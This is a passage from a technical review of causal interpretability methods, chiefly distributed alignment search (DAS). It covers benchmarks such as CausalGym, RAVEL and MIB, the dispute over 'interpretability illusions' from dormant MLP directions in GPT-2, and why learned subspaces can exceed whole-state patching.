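| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

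DAS loses most of its advantage when the methods are scored by selectivity. Its selectivity is about equal to the probe's in the 70-million-parameter model and lower in every larger one. From 1.4 billion parameters upwards, it is also lower than that of difference of means. In the largest model, the gap between DAS's effect and its selectivity suggests that it could get about three quarters of its effect with arbitrary answers. DAS also found effects in an untrained Pythia model.

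Selectivity is also biased, because the probe is trained only on the classes, which are the same in both tasks. It therefore learns the same direction both times, and there is little reason to expect that direction to affect "dog" or "give". The control task shows that DAS can connect information in the state to an arbitrary output, but not that it did so on the real task, where a real connection was available.

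The two methods mostly agree about where the information is. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the negation at the start allows the sentence to continue with "any". Both methods showed this information moving from the first word to "that", then to "has", and finally to the main verb. For finding the site of a variable, the extra power of DAS may therefore matter less than it does for measuring the variable's effect. (Later sections discuss a reanalysis of CausalGym's ranking and a dispute over the logit difference as a score.)

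### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

The two inputs in a CausalGym pair differ in only one feature, so a direction can succeed even if it transfers more than that feature. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this directly. Its benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A method must find a subspace for one attribute, such as a city's continent, in the hidden state at the last token of the city's name.

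In the Cause test, if the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is about Tokyo, swapping the continent subspace should change the answer to "Asia". In the isolation (Iso) test, if the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". The overall score is the average of the accuracies on the two tests.

On prompts that the model answers correctly, a swap with no effect passes every Iso test and fails every Cause test where the two cities differ, so it scores about 50% overall. An overall score near 50% may therefore mean that a method has found nothing, or that it has found the attribute along with several others. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause scores and lowered Iso scores.

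The table gives the scores on Llama-2 7B, for entities and for prompt wordings that were not in the training data. Each is the best score at any layer.

| Method | Training signal | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
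| DAS | Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS, multi-task (MDAS) | Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A neuron mask uses gradient descent to choose which individual neurons to swap. PCA and the sparse autoencoder learn their features without labels, and a classifier then picks the features that predict the attribute. The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict.

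The ranking closely follows how much of the score each method was trained on. The multi-task versions, which add the Iso tests to the loss, do better than the versions trained only on Cause. The fairest comparison is therefore between methods with the same training signal. DAS beats the neuron mask by 4 to 12 points in both such comparisons, which is good evidence that searching over rotated directions helps.

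The subspaces that standard DAS found also contained a lot of information about attributes other than the target. Intervening on its subspace for a city's continent also changed the model's answer about the city's time zone 62% of the time. MDAS separated most attributes much better, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods struggled to separate these same pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in the model rather than in any one method.

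A reasonable average can hide a failure, as Li and colleagues found when they applied their bucketing to MDAS. They trained it to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, but its IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. IIA was about 98% within a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, but swaps between languages usually failed. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the attribute by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

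The 98% doesn't show that the subspace represents English at all. Within an English-speaking bucket, the base and source have the same language, so even a swap with no effect would pass. The subspace may just have too little influence on the answer, since the Iso part of the loss rewards leaving answers unchanged.

### MIB and the 2025 shared task

The causal-variable track of MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, applies DAS and other methods to several kinds of task. The BlackboxNLP workshop used it for a competition in 2025, and Arad and colleagues report the results alongside the benchmark's own baselines. The table gives the IIA, in per cent, at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The PCA and sparse autoencoder baselines learn a mask over their features with the same kind of training signal as DAS, so this comparison is fairer to them than the one in RAVEL.

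| Variable | Whole state | Mask over neurons | Mask over PCA | Mask over autoencoder | DAS | Entry with tanh | Entry with MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 62 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 83 | 89 | 89 |
| City's country | 53 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 64 | 79 | 78 |
| City's language | 57 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| Carry in addition | 45 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 65 | 65 | – |
| Position of correct option | 68 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 91 | – | 94 |

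DAS beat every other baseline on all five variables, with the largest margin for the position of the correct option. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons on any of them, even though autoencoders are meant to give each concept its own feature.

The results for the carry were different in Gemma-2 2B, where DAS scored 35%, the same as whole-state patching, while the three kinds of mask scored 43–44%. Any group of neurons or principal components also spans a subspace, so DAS could in principle have matched these scores with a subspace of the right size. It must have scored lower because of the training or the choice of dimension.

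DAS has a larger lead when scores are averaged over all layers than when each method is scored at its best layer. For the answer letter in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the neuron mask scored 94% at its best layer but averaged 46%, while DAS scored 95% and averaged 86%. DAS may be finding the variable at layers where the other methods miss it, or it may be able to change the answer from almost anywhere. The benchmark has no control task to distinguish these explanations.

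Only one team entered this track of the competition, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the state through a small MLP during training:

$$\hat{x} = \tanh\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x)\big)$$

Here $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and GeLU and tanh are non-linear functions. This lets the method combine features that a rotation can only keep or replace. The simpler entry leaves out the MLP and applies only the tanh. Both improved on DAS by 6 to 15 points for the three city attributes, but the tanh version did not improve on DAS at the best layer for the carry. The two entries scored almost the same wherever both ran, so the MLP added little.

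Arad and colleagues caution that expressive non-linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't have, and they want further checks before anyone treats the entries' subspaces as variables the model uses. On the hierarchical equality task, for example, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that a non-linear map removed the layer-to-layer drop in IIA that a linear map shows.

However, they also describe the MLP as active only during training. If the final test used an ordinary rotation, extra power at test time cannot explain the higher scores. The non-linear functions would instead have helped gradient descent find a better subspace that standard DAS could have represented but did not find.

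## Subspaces that work by waking a dormant pathway

Swapping a subspace can produce the predicted output, on new examples as well as on the training pairs, even when the network doesn't use that subspace. Makelov and colleagues explained how this can happen. DAS looks for a direction with two properties. Its value must differ between the base and the source, because otherwise the swap changes nothing, and moving the state along it must change the output. The direction of a real causal variable has both properties, but a direction can also have them for two unrelated reasons.

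Activations vary along a disconnected direction from one input to another, but this variation doesn't affect the output. Moving the activation along a dormant direction can change the output, but real inputs hardly differ along it. Swapping along either direction alone therefore has little or no effect. Swapping along their sum can change the output, because the difference between the inputs in the disconnected direction makes the swap move the activation along the whole sum, including the dormant direction.

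Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept much of the mathematics but reject the name. Atticus Geiger, who developed DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published at the ICLR conference in 2024.

### A network with three hidden units

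The smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = (0, 2, 1)\cdot h = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The unit h₁ holds x but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ is dormant, because it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it were nonzero. The unit h₃ carries x to the output.

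Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and the direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The base state (1, 0, 1) has a component of 0.71 along v, and the source state (5, 0, 5) has a component of 3.54. The difference is 2.83, so the swap adds 2.83v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| What we swap | State after the swap | Output |
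|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping along v has the same effect on the output as swapping h₃, even though h₃ still holds the base's value. This is true for every pair of inputs, so v has an IIA of 100%. But swapping the whole plane of h₁ and h₂, which contains v, does not change the output (last row of the table). If v held the variable, we would expect swapping the plane to change the output too.

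An equal mixture of the two directions gives the swap its largest effect. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the swap moves the state along the dormant direction by cos α sin α times the difference between the inputs. This factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half, and the output weight of 2 on h₂ compensates for this halving. A search that rewards larger effects should therefore find directions that are roughly half disconnected and half dormant.

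### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The heads that send the name-position signal are in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), and the name movers, which copy the answer, are in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 comes between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task, so it is a good place to look for a direction that changes the output when patched even though the model doesn't normally use it.

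They used DAS to learn one direction in the 3,072 hidden neurons of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data. The two prompts in each test pair differ only in the order of the names. The base might be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", while the source begins "Then, John and Mary". The right answer to both prompts is "Mary", but swapping the name position should change the base's answer to "John", so the swap can't succeed by copying the source's answer.

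The main score is the cut in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one:

$$\text{cut} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the swap}}{\text{logit difference before the swap}}$$

A cut of 0% means no change, 100% means the names become equally likely, and 200% means a full reversal. Before the swap, the logit difference averages about 3.3.

An MLP is convenient here because we can identify some of its disconnected directions exactly. The hidden neurons affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection W, which maps 3,072 numbers to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state must therefore map to zero. They form the null space of W, and the perpendicular directions form its row space. Any direction v is the sum of a null-space part v<sub>n</sub> and a row-space part v<sub>r</sub>. If Δ is the source state minus the base state, a swap along v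 changes the MLP's output by

$$\big(v_n\cdot\Delta + v_r\cdot\Delta\big)\,W v_r$$

The null-space part doesn't affect the direction in which the output moves, but it helps determine how far it moves. The null-space test removes v<sub>n</sub>, rescales v<sub>r</sub> to length one and swaps along the rescaled vector. If most of the movement came from v<sub>n</sub>, the effect of the swap should shrink.

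Every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 affects at least one later component. As a substitute for a true null space, Makelov and colleagues used all directions perpendicular to the 192 dimensions that determine where three name-mover heads attend. The table gives the results.

| What they swapped | MLP: cut | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: cut | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
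| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the learned direction, its row-space part and the whole state all have similar effects. In the MLP, removing a part that cannot affect anything on its own reduces the cut from 46.7% to 13.5%, and swapping the whole hidden state makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. (*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a general account of parts that exceed the whole, which the next section covers.)

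The two parts of the MLP direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. If we assume that the logit difference falls in proportion to what the MLP adds to the stream, we can also estimate each part's share of the movement. The row-space part, once rescaled, keeps 13.5/46.7 = 29% of the effect. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this by 0.75², giving 16%, so about five sixths of the movement comes from the disconnected part.

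Other measurements support this reading. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the stream that most strongly shifts the name-mover heads' attention between the two names. The MLP's output along this direction normally depends only weakly on name position, but depends strongly on it after the swap. The direction DAS learned in the stream has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with this attention direction, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Among the components that write to the learned stream direction, only the heads already known to send the position signal gave different values for the two name orders.

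Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 dimensions to test whether the MLP holds the position in a larger subspace, of which one direction captures only a part. Swapping the 100-dimensional MLP subspace cut the logit difference by 62% and flipped 13% of answers. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a null-space and a row-space part and swapped all 200 resulting dimensions at once. Although this larger subspace contains the original one, swapping it cut the logit difference by only 17% and flipped 2% of answers. In the residual stream, the same enlargement left the cut at about 200%. The MLP result resembles the toy network, where swapping v changes the output but swapping the plane that contains it doesn't.

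### Whether 4% counts as finding anything

Wu and colleagues regard the MLP result, an IIA of 4%, as a failure to find any relevant structure, so they do not think it needs an explanation. GPT-2 small answers 91.6% of these prompts correctly, and their alignments in Alpaca scored around 85%. A researcher who used DAS in the usual way would have seen the 4% and looked elsewhere.

They also object to the logit measure. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by 50%, from 0.020 to 0.010, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

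This warning about ratios is fair, but it does not apply to the IOI experiment. The logit difference starts at about 3.3, so a 46.7% cut lowers it by roughly 1.5. The odds for the correct name drop from about 27:1 to about 6:1. The answer rarely flips because the model strongly favoured the correct name to begin with.

Makelov and colleagues argue that accuracy is too coarse a measure for a single component, because several components usually contribute to the answer. Four heads write the position signal, and three heads do most of the reading. Three components that each halve the logit difference would together change the answer, but each alone would have an IIA near zero.

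In their reply, Wu and colleagues support this point by running DAS on the IOI task at many sites, training each direction on 200 pairs. For name position, they obtained an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP's hidden neurons, which reproduces the original result. They then traced the signal through layer 8 and found an IIA of about 11% in the stream entering the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving it. But each of the layer's heads scored 0% when tested separately.

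Wu and colleagues infer that the information is spread across the heads. Leaving head 6 or head 10 out of a combined alignment caused the largest drops in IIA, and these are the two heads in layer 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Yet the two together reached an IIA of less than 20%. A component with an IIA of 0% can therefore still contribute, so an IIA of 4% can't by itself show that the MLP direction is negligible.

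Both sides still agree that name position appears in the residual stream around layer 8 and that attention puts it there. Wu and colleagues also searched the 16 tokens before the last one, joined into a single state, and found an IIA of only 3%. On this task, the practical risk is limited for a researcher who compares sites and reports accuracy, but it would be greater for someone who studied only that MLP and saw only the logit difference.

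### Why almost any MLP in the middle would do

Makelov and colleagues argue that we should expect a direction like this in nearly every MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

The dormant half exists because the down-projection's outputs span all 768 dimensions of the stream, so for any direction in the stream, some combination of hidden neurons would write to it. The MLP can therefore write to the direction that later heads read for name position, even if it never does so on this task.

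The disconnected half exists because an MLP takes in the whole stream and expands it fourfold. Any information in the stream is likely to be present in the hidden neurons too, and three quarters of their dimensions lie in the null space. The non-linear function between the two matrices could destroy that information, so Makelov and colleagues tested whether it does. They added or subtracted a random direction in the stream of GPT-2 small, scaled to a thousandth of the stream's length, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden neurons to tell which they had done. The classifier was right 83% of the time, rising to 99.6% when they scaled the direction to a tenth of the stream's length.

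This argument doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned, so an MLP with random weights can serve as a control. Makelov and colleagues built one, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They ran it alongside the real MLP, because replacing the real one might have made the model produce nonsense. They then trained a direction on the random MLP's hidden neurons, swapped activations along it, and added only the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the residual stream. This direction reduced the logit difference more than the one trained in the real MLP.

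An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names. Its hidden neurons contain information about the name position only because they receive the residual stream, and that information affects the answer only because DAS found a direction that connects the two. The real MLP might still use name position, but finding such a direction in it is not evidence that it does, because DAS can find one equally well in random weights.

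### Factual recall and fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in factual recall. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They selected 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly, covering eight relations. For each pair and each MLP layer, they trained a separate direction so that swapping activations along it at the last token of the landmark's name would make the model answer one prompt with the other's answer.

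Swapping activations along the learned directions often changed the answer. Swapping along only their row-space parts did not, and swapping the MLP's whole hidden state had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues report that the difference between the two states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the direction's null-space part and about 0.4 with its row-space part. Most of the difference between the two landmarks along these directions therefore could not affect the rest of the model.

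Wu and colleagues' criticism of this experiment is their most convincing. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction, which had thousands of adjustable numbers, to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Nobody would expect such a direction to work for other facts. The hypothesis, that the model returns the source's answer, is also trivial. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would pass such a test, and say they would not endorse the design.

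The criticism explains why success was easy, but not why swapping one direction in an MLP changed the answer when swapping the whole MLP did not. If the layer held the answer in any ordinary sense, swapping all of it should have changed the answer too. The experiment therefore shows that training on one pair readily produces directions of this kind, but it gives little evidence about DAS trained on many pairs. The published version of the paper similarly says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But overfitting does not explain the IOI result, because the names and template in that test were new.

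The factual recall experiment also led to an explanation of a puzzle in fact editing. ROME (rank-one model editing) is a method that changes what a model recalls by adding a simple matrix to the down-projection of one MLP:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

Its developers chose where to edit using experiments that seemed to show where the model stores facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that such edits also work in layers where the same kind of experiment indicates that the fact is not stored.

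Makelov and colleagues prove that every swap along a single direction has an equivalent edit. The swap changes the MLP's output on the base state by (v · Δ)Wv. If a is this vector and b is any vector whose dot product with the base state is 1, the edited matrix gives the same output as the swap on that state. The edit applies to every token and the swap to only one, but the two succeeded about equally often in their tests.

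They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the approximations were close to the original edits by every measure they used. When they removed the null-space part of each direction, the interventions raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase.

An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues do not count this against ROME, since an editing method is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. The objection to training on one pair does not apply here, because the algebra holds for any direction and ROME is meant to change one fact at a time.

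### A faithful unit fails the same test

In their main argument, Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to h₃, the unit in the toy network that everyone agrees carries the signal, and find that h₃ fails.

The output weights (0, 2, 1) act as the down-projection, so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The row-space part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the row-space part without rescaling it adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the base state. The output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. Because this test rejects h₃, it can't be a test for illusions.

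The same calculation for the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives an output of 2.6, so it keeps 40% of its effect. The test therefore rejects the faithful unit and ranks it below the illusory direction. The direction (1, 0, 1) is an even more natural choice, because every state that the network produces lies on the line through it, and swapping along that line turns the base state into exactly the source state. But it does worse on the test, as its row-space part keeps only 10% of the effect.

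However, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the row-space part to length one before swapping. After rescaling, the row-space part of h₃ becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and swapping along it gives an output of 5, so the whole effect survives. Rescaling therefore makes h₃ look less illusory, whereas Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make h₃ look even more so.

| Direction | Output after a full swap | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
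|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 (20%) | 5 (100%) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 (40%) | 5 (100%) |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 5 | 1.4 (10%) | 5 (100%) |

This doesn't fix the test in the toy network, because the illusory direction also passes. The network has only one output, which depends only on the hidden state's component along a single line. All three directions therefore have the same row-space part after rescaling, and swapping along that line always replaces the base's output with the source's. So the test can't distinguish the directions after rescaling, and it ranks them wrongly without it.

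Wu and colleagues are therefore right that a large null-space component does not make a direction illusory. As they point out, training doesn't force the differences that inputs produce in the states to stay out of the null space of the next computation, so a direction that tracks those differences will usually have a disconnected component.

The GPT-2 evidence survives this better than the toy example does. The down-projection there has a row space of 768 dimensions rather than one, so the row-space parts of different directions can have very different effects, and a direction does not pass automatically. The test also gives the same ranking under either convention. With rescaling, the direction in the residual stream keeps 91% of its effect and the one in the MLP keeps 29%. Without rescaling, we would expect about 75% and 16%, since 91% of the stream direction's length lies in its row space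 and the effect scales with the square of that length. (These two figures assume that the output changes in proportion to the size of the swap.)

The toy network also differs from GPT-2 in that its real signal passes through the same layer as the illusory direction. In GPT-2, the name position can bypass the MLP along the residual stream. We can imitate this by grouping h₁ and h₂ as the MLP and treating h₃ as the stream. The group's null space is then h₁ and its row space is h₂. Swapping only h₂, the row-space part of the illusory direction, does nothing, rescaled or not, and neither does swapping the whole group. Both tests now expose the illusory direction, and their results resemble those for the real MLP.

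### One sum with two readings

Whether we should draw that box is the real disagreement. If we turn the axes of h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees, the coordinates along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 both hold x/√2, and their output weights are √2 and −√2. The network then computes

$$y = x - x + x$$

For the base 1 and the source 5, swapping the first term gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and swapping the last gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network can implement the copying in two ways and that both alignments are correct. No set of axes is privileged in causal abstraction, so it provides no grounds for calling either alignment an illusion.

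Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. They give a set of axes in which the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the signal and h₃ is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The hidden layer as a whole, considered alone, does not determine which of the two really carries the signal.

They resist the same conclusion for GPT-2. Exchanging the roles of the two directions would mean mixing the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they regard MLP layers and attention heads as separate parts with different functions. Heads contribute most to tasks like IOI, which manipulate text in the prompt, while studies have linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs. Alternatively, the MLP might represent name position twice, with opposite effects that cancel. Some whole attention heads do oppose others in this way, so cancellation is conceivable. But by the argument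 of the previous sections, every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair of representations, including MLPs with random weights.

That makes cancellation a poor description of what GPT-2 does on ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues prefer to call these directions discoveries about distributed representations, and they would find confirmed examples interesting as evidence of latent causal structure. That label is reasonable for describing what the model could be made to do, but researchers usually use DAS to study how the model arrives at its answer when nobody intervenes.

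Makelov and colleagues plotted the MLP states of many prompts along both parts of the learned direction and found that the null-space part separated the two name orders much more clearly. Wu and colleagues also object that such plots show only correlation. This is true, but the evidence for a dormant pathway comes mainly from swaps, including the swap of the whole MLP.

### Checks that both sides could accept

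Much of the dispute is about what to call the result, and the two papers imply similar advice about how to avoid being misled. Wu and colleagues ask for many input pairs for training, separate pairs for testing, and a hypothesis with more content than "return the source's answer". The IOI experiment meets these conditions, but the factual recall experiment does not. Reporting both accuracy and the change in log odds also helps. Makelov and colleagues already report both, and Wu and colleagues welcome measures other than IIA.

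Swapping the whole state at the same site takes almost no compute. In the MLP, this check would have given reason to doubt the result without any argument about null spaces, because the learned direction cut the logit difference by 46.7% while the whole state increased it. Testing an MLP with random weights takes slightly more compute and directly measures what DAS can achieve at a site where there is nothing to find.

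Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP. Everything that earlier layers send forward at a token position has to pass through the stream, so the real signal can't bypass the site. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. The toy network's hidden layer is also a bottleneck, and it still contains the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂. (A later section discusses the unnatural states that such swaps produce.)

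*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice by swapping subspaces only in the residual stream and inspecting by hand what they seem to represent. It also chooses the subspaces differently, dividing the state into parts that carry as little information about each other as possible, with no reward for changing the output. In the toy network, this would rule out the split between (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), because each coordinate determines the other. It would also rule out separating h₃ from h₁, because they hold the same number. The natural choice under this criterion is the line through (1, 0, 1), and swapping along it gives a state that the network also produces without intervention.

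Tracing which components write to a learned direction and which read from it is the most informative check. For the name-position direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found the expected heads doing both. Wu and colleagues, using only DAS and IIA, also traced the signal to attention in layer 8, and found that the most important reader in layer 9 was head 9, a known name mover. The MLP direction has no comparable pathway in normal operation, because the MLP barely writes name position to the stream until the swap.

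## When a learned part changes the output more than the whole state

In the MLP of GPT-2 small, swapping one learned direction cut the logit difference by nearly half, while swapping the whole state slightly increased it. Learned directions also changed the output more than whole-state patching at sites that clearly carry the relevant information. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In Pythia-1b, for example, Arora and colleagues reported averages of 10.74 for DAS and 4.23 for whole-state patching. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used DAS to find a direction for positive or negative sentiment in Pythia-1.4b. Swapping it moved the logit difference by 109.8% of the gap between the two inputs, although copying the whole state at the same site moves it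 by exactly 100%.

Swapping a learned part can change the output more than swapping the whole state, which is odd because the whole state contains the part. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz argue that most of the surplus comes from the loss that DAS minimises rather than the network. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no learning, so it can only pass on what the network computed from the source input. They measure a swap's effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Replacing the entire input gives the total effect, T.

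### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state, which gives the rate at which the log odds change as the state moves in each direction. If the changes are small, moving the state by a vector v changes the log odds by w · v. Copying the whole state therefore has an effect of w · Δ. A swap along a direction d of length one moves the state by (d · Δ)d, so its effect is

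$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

If we choose a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta$$

One direction can then exceed the whole only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The best direction lies halfway between the two vectors, 22.5 degrees from each.

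| What we swap | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but swapping along the slanted direction moves it by 0.354. The perpendicular swap moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction, which is the only reason that swap has a negative effect. This negative effect can therefore occur even if the network contains nothing that opposes the answer.

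If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on the coordinate that changed, so copying the whole state has no effect. Copying only along the direction at 45 degrees still has an effect of 1/2. This direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as in the previous section. The same formula therefore covers that case and milder ones where copying the whole state does have an effect.

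How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. For a direction in their plane, at an angle φ from Δ, the effect is

$$\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta-\varphi) = \tfrac12\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\,\big[\cos\theta+\cos(2\varphi-\theta)\big]$$

This is largest at φ = θ/2. Dividing it by the whole-state effect, $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$, gives

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

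The ratio is 1.2 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. A swap along Δ or w has the same effect as swapping the whole state, and a swap along any direction between them has a larger effect.

The network with three hidden units from the previous section is linear, so the formula is exact there. Its θ is about 72 degrees. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, copying the whole state changes the output to 5, but swapping along the best direction changes it to 9.3.

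DAS learns one direction for many pairs, which can limit the surplus. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. The whole-state effect is 1 for each pair, but the effect along any single direction averages 1/2 across the two.

### Which losses select such directions

The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a swap raises the probability of the source's answer, even above the probability the network gives that answer on the source input. Suppose the network gives it 80%. A swap that reproduces this has a loss of 0.22, while a swap that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore moves towards the second swap if some direction can achieve it. Tigges and colleagues trained their sentiment direction on the logit difference, which improves without limit as the effect grows.

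A squared error aimed at T differs because it penalises a swap for overshooting T as well as for falling short. Probes and differences of means do not use the swap's effect. If the inputs all move the state along one line, the difference of means lies along that line, and the formula predicts that swapping along it has the same effect as swapping the whole state.

### Experiments at the last state before the output

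Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks, including all of CausalGym, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the output of the last layer at the last token. Nothing can bypass this site, so whole-state patching there has an effect of exactly T. For each model and task, they trained one-dimensional DAS with several losses from the same three random starts.

When trained with a cross-entropy loss, DAS clearly exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. With a squared-error loss, the median distance from T was only 3%. The starting directions, training pairs and site were the same, so the difference must come from the loss.

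The angle between the readout direction and the mean change of the state also predicted how large the surplus could be. In tasks that always contrast the same two answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which the formula allows an effect of up to 3.3 times T. In the thirteen models with uncapped logits, the angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on the test pairs, with each model's median error between 2.1% and 5.6%.

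Tanyel and Ayvaz considered several other explanations:

- **Unfinished training.** Ten passes over the data, instead of one, left cross-entropy DAS in much the same place.
- **A second feature that pushes the other way.** CausalGym's agreement pairs can change both the noun and whether it is singular or plural. On new pairs that changed only singular to plural, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases.
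- **Overfitting.** On IOI templates that were not used for training, DAS exceeded T in all 13 models tested. A direction can push too hard in the same way on every input, so new examples do not expose the problem.

The surplus often disappeared on test sentences of a different kind. For example, sentiment directions trained on one movie-review template had a median effect of 0.83 T on another. On IOI with twenty names, no single direction reached T in any model, but DAS with 16 dimensions exceeded it, so the problem isn't confined to single directions.

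Another exception supports the explanation based on the loss. Of the 28 cases where some direction clearly exceeded T but cross-entropy DAS did not, 27 were tasks where the base's answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of about 0.5% or less. Lowering that probability further would greatly increase the log odds but barely reduce the cross-entropy, because the source's answer would gain so little probability. DAS therefore left most of that possible effect unused.

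### Inside the network

At most sites inside a network, information can reach the output by other routes, so patching the whole state has an effect, G, that is usually smaller than T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured G in six models of up to a billion parameters.

One example is the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", whose answer is "great". The source prompt uses "vile" and "hated" instead, and its answer is "terrible". At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state from the source had an effect of 0.09 T, while copying only the part along the direction DAS learned had an effect of 0.86 T. Across all tasks, DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

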